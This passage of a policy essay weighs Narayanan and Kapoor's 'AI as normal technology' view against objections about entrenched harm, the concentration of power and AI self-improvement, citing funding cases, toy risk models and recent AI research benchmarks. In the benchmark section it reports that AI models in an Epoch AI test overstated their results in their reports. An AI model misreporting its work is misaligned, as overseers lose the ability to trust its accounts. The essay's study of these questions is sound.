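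Public money has the opposite weakness, because a hostile government can stop paying. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks the AI safety field has built real capacity without the political support to protect it. It made a small grant of $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly for polling and press work in defence of Britain's AI safety bodies.

**Multi-year funds.** Congress used to approve money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, to keep politicians from punishing stations for their coverage. In July 2025, after President Trump had accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress cancelled the $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years. The Senate vote was 51 to 48, and the corporation then closed. Advance funding had discouraged small cuts for decades, but it gave no protection against a majority that wanted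 to end the funding entirely.

Many stations survived the closure because they had several sources of income, and federal money made up only about 15% of public broadcasting's income on average. Some rural stations had relied on it for more than half of their income, so the places with the fewest other sources of news lost the most. Private foundations raised nearly $37 million in emergency help, about 7% of what Congress had been giving each year.

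Spreading funding across several sources also makes a total loss less likely but partial losses more likely. Suppose each of four funders has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others. A newsroom that relies on one of them has a 20% chance of losing its whole budget. If all four contribute equally, that chance falls to one in 625, but the chance of losing at least a quarter of the budget is 59%. The newsroom would have to hold reserves and expect frequent small crises.

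**Levies fixed in law.** German households pay a monthly fee for public broadcasting, and an independent commission works out how much the broadcasters need. In 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, blocked a rise of 86 cents. The Federal Constitutional Court imposed the rise the following year, holding that the states had to fund the broadcasters properly. The levy survived this political attack only because the attackers didn't control the court.

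One advantage of a levy on AI companies is that the money would grow with the industry and so, roughly, with the harm. A 1% levy on sales of $50 billion a year would raise $500 million, nearly as much as Congress used to give to public broadcasting. But newspapers funded by the levy would earn more as AI companies sold more. A newspaper that campaigned for limits on AI would be campaigning against its own income, although the effect on any single newspaper would be slight.

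An organisation that lives off an endowment doesn't need anyone to approve its funding each year. When the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research grants in 2025, the university, which had an endowment of over $50 billion, sued and won in the district court. Columbia had an endowment of nearly $15 billion and still agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle a similar dispute. A large endowment therefore makes resistance possible, but not necessarily likely. Congress also raised the tax on the richest universities' endowments to 8% in the summer of 2025.

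A government that controls both the legislature and the courts can defeat any of these arrangements, but each one makes cutting a watchdog's funding slower and more conspicuous. In the toy model, more money raises k and a better rule for who controls the money lowers c, so a large budget that a president can cancel raises k without lowering c.

### Aims without prices

Narayanan and Kapoor list good aims but give no costed plan. It would be unfair to expect a budget from an essay that sets out a worldview, but the resilience reply needs one. They don't say how much a government should spend on technical staff, how high the tax on AI companies should be, or who would choose which newspapers get subsidies. That last point is crucial because a minister who hands out subsidies can reward friendly papers.

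Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that people discuss building and aligning AI in great detail but treat preparing society as a list of areas that need "reimagining". This criticism applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor than to the AI executives it is aimed at, because they propose specific measures that a legislature could pass, such as duties to report incidents and legal protection for researchers.

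The cost of some resilience measures is easy to estimate. Northwestern University counted 213 American counties without any local news source in 2025. If a reporter costs $100,000 a year, including an editor's time and legal insurance, two reporters in each county would cost $42.6 million a year. Funding them permanently would take an endowment of about $1.07 billion, paying out 4% a year, which is close to what the OpenAI Foundation approved in grants in eight months. The estimate is crude, and two reporters can't replace a newspaper. But if it is right to within a factor of five, the country can afford it, and the hard part is deciding who holds the endowment and appoints the editors.

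STABL, Narayanan and Kapoor's new research organisation, could supply some of what is missing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, and to propose ways to improve resilience and revitalise institutions. They disagree with people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. On this approach, a resilience budget might pay for new institutions as well as supporting old ones, which matters if the old ones were failing before AI arrived.

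Their first research direction, though, is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, which has little to do with whether a court can overrule a minister. Money can also create new institutions more easily than it can give them authority. A new auditing institute can publish a report on a welfare agency's software within a year or two, but only a court or a legislature can make the agency stop using the software.

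## Irreversible harm and the burden of proof

Courts and legislatures could lose the power to make an agency stop using faulty software, and nobody knows how likely that is. Better data on AI would narrow the range of plausible estimates. But people who agreed on that range could still want different policies, because they disagree about how much weight to give an unlikely but permanent loss and about who should have to prove their case before anyone acts.

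### What a median leaves out

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they aim to describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Suppose a country faces ten equally likely futures. In six, the damage to its institutions levels off, and in four it grows until nobody can correct anything. The damage levels off in the median future, just as it would if it leveled off in all ten. Someone can therefore agree with the essay about the median and still find the risk intolerable.

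In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be broadly wrong than slightly wrong, because their claims rest on one account of how technology affects society. The median is therefore less useful to planners, who need to know about both the futures in which that account holds and the very different ones in which it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers plan for more than the median outcome by preferring robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Funding for local newspapers meets this standard however AI develops. But waiting to see what goes wrong is also a policy, and it isn't harmless if its assumption that institutions will still work when the harm appears turns out to be false.

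Critics think permanent harms need extra caution because resilience depends on learning from mistakes. After the Flash Crash, regulators could try a rule, see how it worked and adjust it. A society that has lost the institutions it uses to correct mistakes may understand what went wrong but be unable to act on it.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument about wild land in a 1974 paper. If a developer can't restore the land afterwards, and people expect to learn more about its value, it is worth waiting even when development looks slightly better on average.

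Their reasoning applies to an invented case. A welfare agency is considering software that has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 3 points and a 10% chance of wrecking the appeals system, a permanent loss of 20 points. Adopting it now is worth 0.7 points on average. If the agency could find out whether the software was safe by waiting a year and giving up half a point of the benefits, waiting would be worth 2.25 points. But if it could repair the appeals system for 2 points, adopting the software immediately would be worth 2.5 points and waiting would be a mistake, even though the chance of damage would still be 10%.

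This assumes that a year of waiting would reveal the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can establish AI's risks before deployment, and they may be right about most of them. A trial in one city, with the old appeals staff still in their jobs, would give some of the information at much lower risk, but it wouldn't reveal slow effects such as staff losing their skills.

### Risks that nobody can measure

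Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty that it mostly can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That number reflected poor measurements, and further observation settled the matter. A 10% estimate for the chance of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation won't do much to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment, meaning disasters in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, in this category.

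Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in the summer of 2025. He thinks the distinction is incoherent because estimates of the probability of nuclear war are no better grounded. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%.

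Alexander also thinks that setting speculative risks aside is dangerous, even if "speculative" is a meaningful category. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between people who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and people who pointed out that very bad scenarios seldom happen. At the time, predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions. Alexander thinks the second group treated great uncertainty as if it were evidence of safety. He admits that other scares came to nothing, perhaps including the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but he is only asking people to use their best judgement when they can't be certain.

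His argument concerns superintelligence, and the part most relevant to entrenchment is in an appendix. He points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as real. If they can worry about this erosion without a model, they can't dismiss the possibility that it becomes permanent merely because nobody has modelled that either.

The risk of entrenchment is arguably easier to estimate than the risk from superintelligence, because researchers have counted how often declining democracies recover. Over the past 30 years, more than a third of the declines that began in democracies led to a breakdown that had not reversed. These cases don't show how advanced AI would affect that rate, but they provide a starting point for an estimate.

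The asteroid comparison also fails in one respect. Astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance, but in the toy model, societies with and without a tipping point look almost the same while new harm stays low, so the observation that distinguishes them may come too late to help.

### When precaution concentrates power

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that precaution can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Limiting who can have powerful AI gives the government or company that enforces the limits power over everyone else. They write that defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating power and controlling AI centrally. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, and they think the way to defend against those people is to keep power from concentrating.

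"AI as Normal Technology" extends the argument to the design of AI products. Governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy AI and individual users can all hold some control over a system. Nonproliferation usually places control as close to governments as possible, while resilience places it as close to users as possible.

One of their examples is a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. It might refuse more terrorists, but its developer would also hold a record of what millions of people had searched for. Another is a developer that builds large organisations of AI agents under its own control instead of supplying agents to existing organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures give AI systems the autonomy and resources that make them dangerous.

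Suppose a country's total risk from AI is 6 points, with 4 from misuse, such as terrorism and fraud, and 2 from concentrated power. The government then allows only a few licensed firms to build strong models, which cuts the risk from misuse to 1. Licensing lowers the total only if the risk from concentrated power stays below 5.

| Policy and resulting concentration risk | Total risk | Total if concentration counts double | Total if misuse counts double |
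|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing, 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Licensing, 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Licensing, 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Licensing, 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Licensing, 5 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Licensing, 6 | 7 | 13 | 8 |

These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates as ungrounded. Car insurers can set prices from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk offers neither basis. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The example is still useful because it shows what a supporter of licensing has to believe about concentration.

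In the last two columns, permanent harm counts for more. If concentrated power is harder to undo than misuse, and so counts double, licensing helps only if the risk from concentration stays below 3.5. If the worst misuse is an engineered pandemic, and misuse counts double, licensing helps up to a concentration risk of 8. Taking permanent harm seriously therefore doesn't automatically favour strict controls on AI, since the controls may be hard to undo as well. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but the licensed firms would have the money and motive to defend it.

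The AI Futures Project disputes that its policies would concentrate power. Alexander writes that few if any safety groups want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and that most proposed laws have exempted open-source projects. He prefers rules for large companies and treaties between countries, which he thinks would reduce both kinds of risk. In the example, that would mean cutting both the 2 and the 4.

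He also doubts that spreading AI widely makes governments better at responding to surprises. He says a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is probably true, but the government could also use those banks to cut off a newspaper's money.

The concentration argument applies to limits on who can have AI, not to limits on what the state can do with it. A legislature could forbid police to run facial recognition on protests, or forbid a ministry to deny benefits using software whose decisions nobody can reconstruct. No company would gain a monopoly from these rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's liberal objection doesn't apply either, because the rules restrict officials rather than citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor already prefer regulating AI's use to regulating its development, so this kind of precaution fits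 their view fairly well.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who say AI will break established patterns, and on people who want to restrict freedom. It may be fairer to put it on anyone whose proposal could weaken a court, an election or the press, and to ask them to show beforehand how people could undo the change. This burden would fall on a police force that wanted to track protesters, and on a government that wanted to license AI companies.

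Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest designing AI systems so that people can reverse the systems' actions. A welfare office could adopt software reversibly by keeping enough trained staff to decide claims without it. The office would have to pay those staff every year and might never need them. A bigger weakness is that rulers who want surveillance tools may also control the legislature that assigns the burden of proof.

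### Being ready to change course

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they may be wrong. They recommend that policymakers "cautiously" pursue policies such as open model releases, which could make a superintelligence harder to control, while improving their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. Changing course requires somebody to notice the change, enough people to agree about what it means, and somebody with the authority to act.

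Narayanan and Kapoor have thought most about how to notice warning signs. They call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key thing to track, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform parts of society. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. People could argue at length about whether any assistant now on sale meets that description.

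All these signals are about AI, and none measures whether courts can still overrule ministers or whether newspapers still send reporters to courthouses. In the toy model, harm can build towards the tipping point for years even if AI doesn't improve, so a warning system that tracked only AI's abilities and adoption could miss it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to keep disagreeing about AI risk, because the two camps' differences are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". If so, experts will probably also disagree about whether AI's trajectory has changed. A government that benefits from the current trajectory could then choose to follow the experts who see no reason to change it.

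The most serious problem is that changing course requires a legislature, court or regulator with the authority to reverse a policy that some people have come to depend on. These bodies can still act after an ordinary accident, but a self-entrenching harm weakens them. The clause therefore protects people much better if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence than if they are wrong about entrenchment. They wrote it about superintelligence, however, and did not offer it as an answer to the entrenchment objection. Even a strong authority cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

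One partial solution is to make some decisions expire. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it gave several of the new surveillance powers an end date. It later made most of them permanent but kept renewing two temporarily, until it failed to agree on a renewal in March 2020 and both lapsed. An expiry date means that a power ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. But these two powers lasted more than 18 years, and a legislature that has stopped checking the government will renew whatever the government asks for.

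### Whether AI is starting to improve itself

The two camps disagree most about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it to begin within two to ten years of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even then, obstacles outside the AI system would prevent it from becoming a superintelligence. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, so evidence that it is getting closer should reduce confidence in their view.

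In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as reviewers for a leading conference would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested promising ideas on small datasets, some of them synthetic, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They left more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats to it. A second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

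Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the researchers, so they were testing a claim that matters to their own theory. They published the reviews and invited other experts to judge. The larger limitation is that the main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have appeared since.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time. The models also overstated their results in their reports.

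AI companies' own figures show much faster progress on narrower work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also said that people still set its research priorities, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

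In a November follow-up under the same main title, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

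Agents are improving quickly at tasks with a clear goal, but in mid-2026 they were still poor at deciding which questions to pursue and when to abandon an approach. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a gap of this kind. But a doubling time of seven months makes it hard to be confident that the gap will still exist in 2028, and better models may fix the remaining weaknesses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone relying on a warning. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

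Self-improving AI would make entrenchment more likely, because governments would have less time to change course and the strongest systems would belong to the few companies that developed it first. Its absence would be much less reassuring than it might seem, because the entrenchment objection also applies to ordinary AI.

### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in the guide that his response "mostly talks past us", for example on the limits of human forecasting. Alexander had argued that evolution had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. They replied that they had never meant unaided human biology, because people's abilities come largely from their tools, including AI. They said moderated conversations worked better than written rebuttals, and that they had joined eight to ten of them over the past year.

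Alexander's complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor won't commit to dates also went unresolved. He guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they expected transformative AI in 50 to 100 years. He argued that even a distant crisis deserves early preparation, and gave antibiotic resistance as one example of a problem that earlier generations could have prevented. It is also a good analogy for a self-entrenching harm, since overusing a drug makes it ineffective against the infections that result. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to such requests for scenarios by saying that detailed forecasts of 2035 or 2045 only make sense within the other camp's worldview.

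The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two camps together and wrote the first draft of a joint statement. The statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. Kokotajlo's group accepts that AI is a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade.

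They also agree on several policies. The last column below is an interpretation of how each would affect entrenchment.

| Shared recommendation | Whom it mainly affects | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | AI developers | Exposes faulty models, but not how a police force uses them |
| More technical expertise in government | Public agencies | Helps inspectors, and also the offices they inspect |
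| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, including government decisions | Agencies and companies | Keeps a person whom a court can question, unless that person approves everything |
| Defences that work even if alignment fails | Developers and users of AI | Limit what a faulty system can do, but not what its owner can do |
| Watching for rapid, secret gains in AI capability | Governments and AI companies | Could reveal one route to concentrated power |
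| Spreading AI through the economy, including for defence | Businesses and public services | Helps defenders, but may spread dependence on the same tools |

The joint statement does not discuss entrenchment or the concentration of power. It comes closest when it warns that secrecy would hinder oversight. The omission is surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and one of the two endings of *AI 2027* leaves a small committee in control of superintelligent AI.

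The statement's origin may explain the gap. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. They were comparing predictions about what AI would be able to do. The question of whether courts and elections will keep working doesn't divide the two camps in the same way, because someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 could give the same answer.
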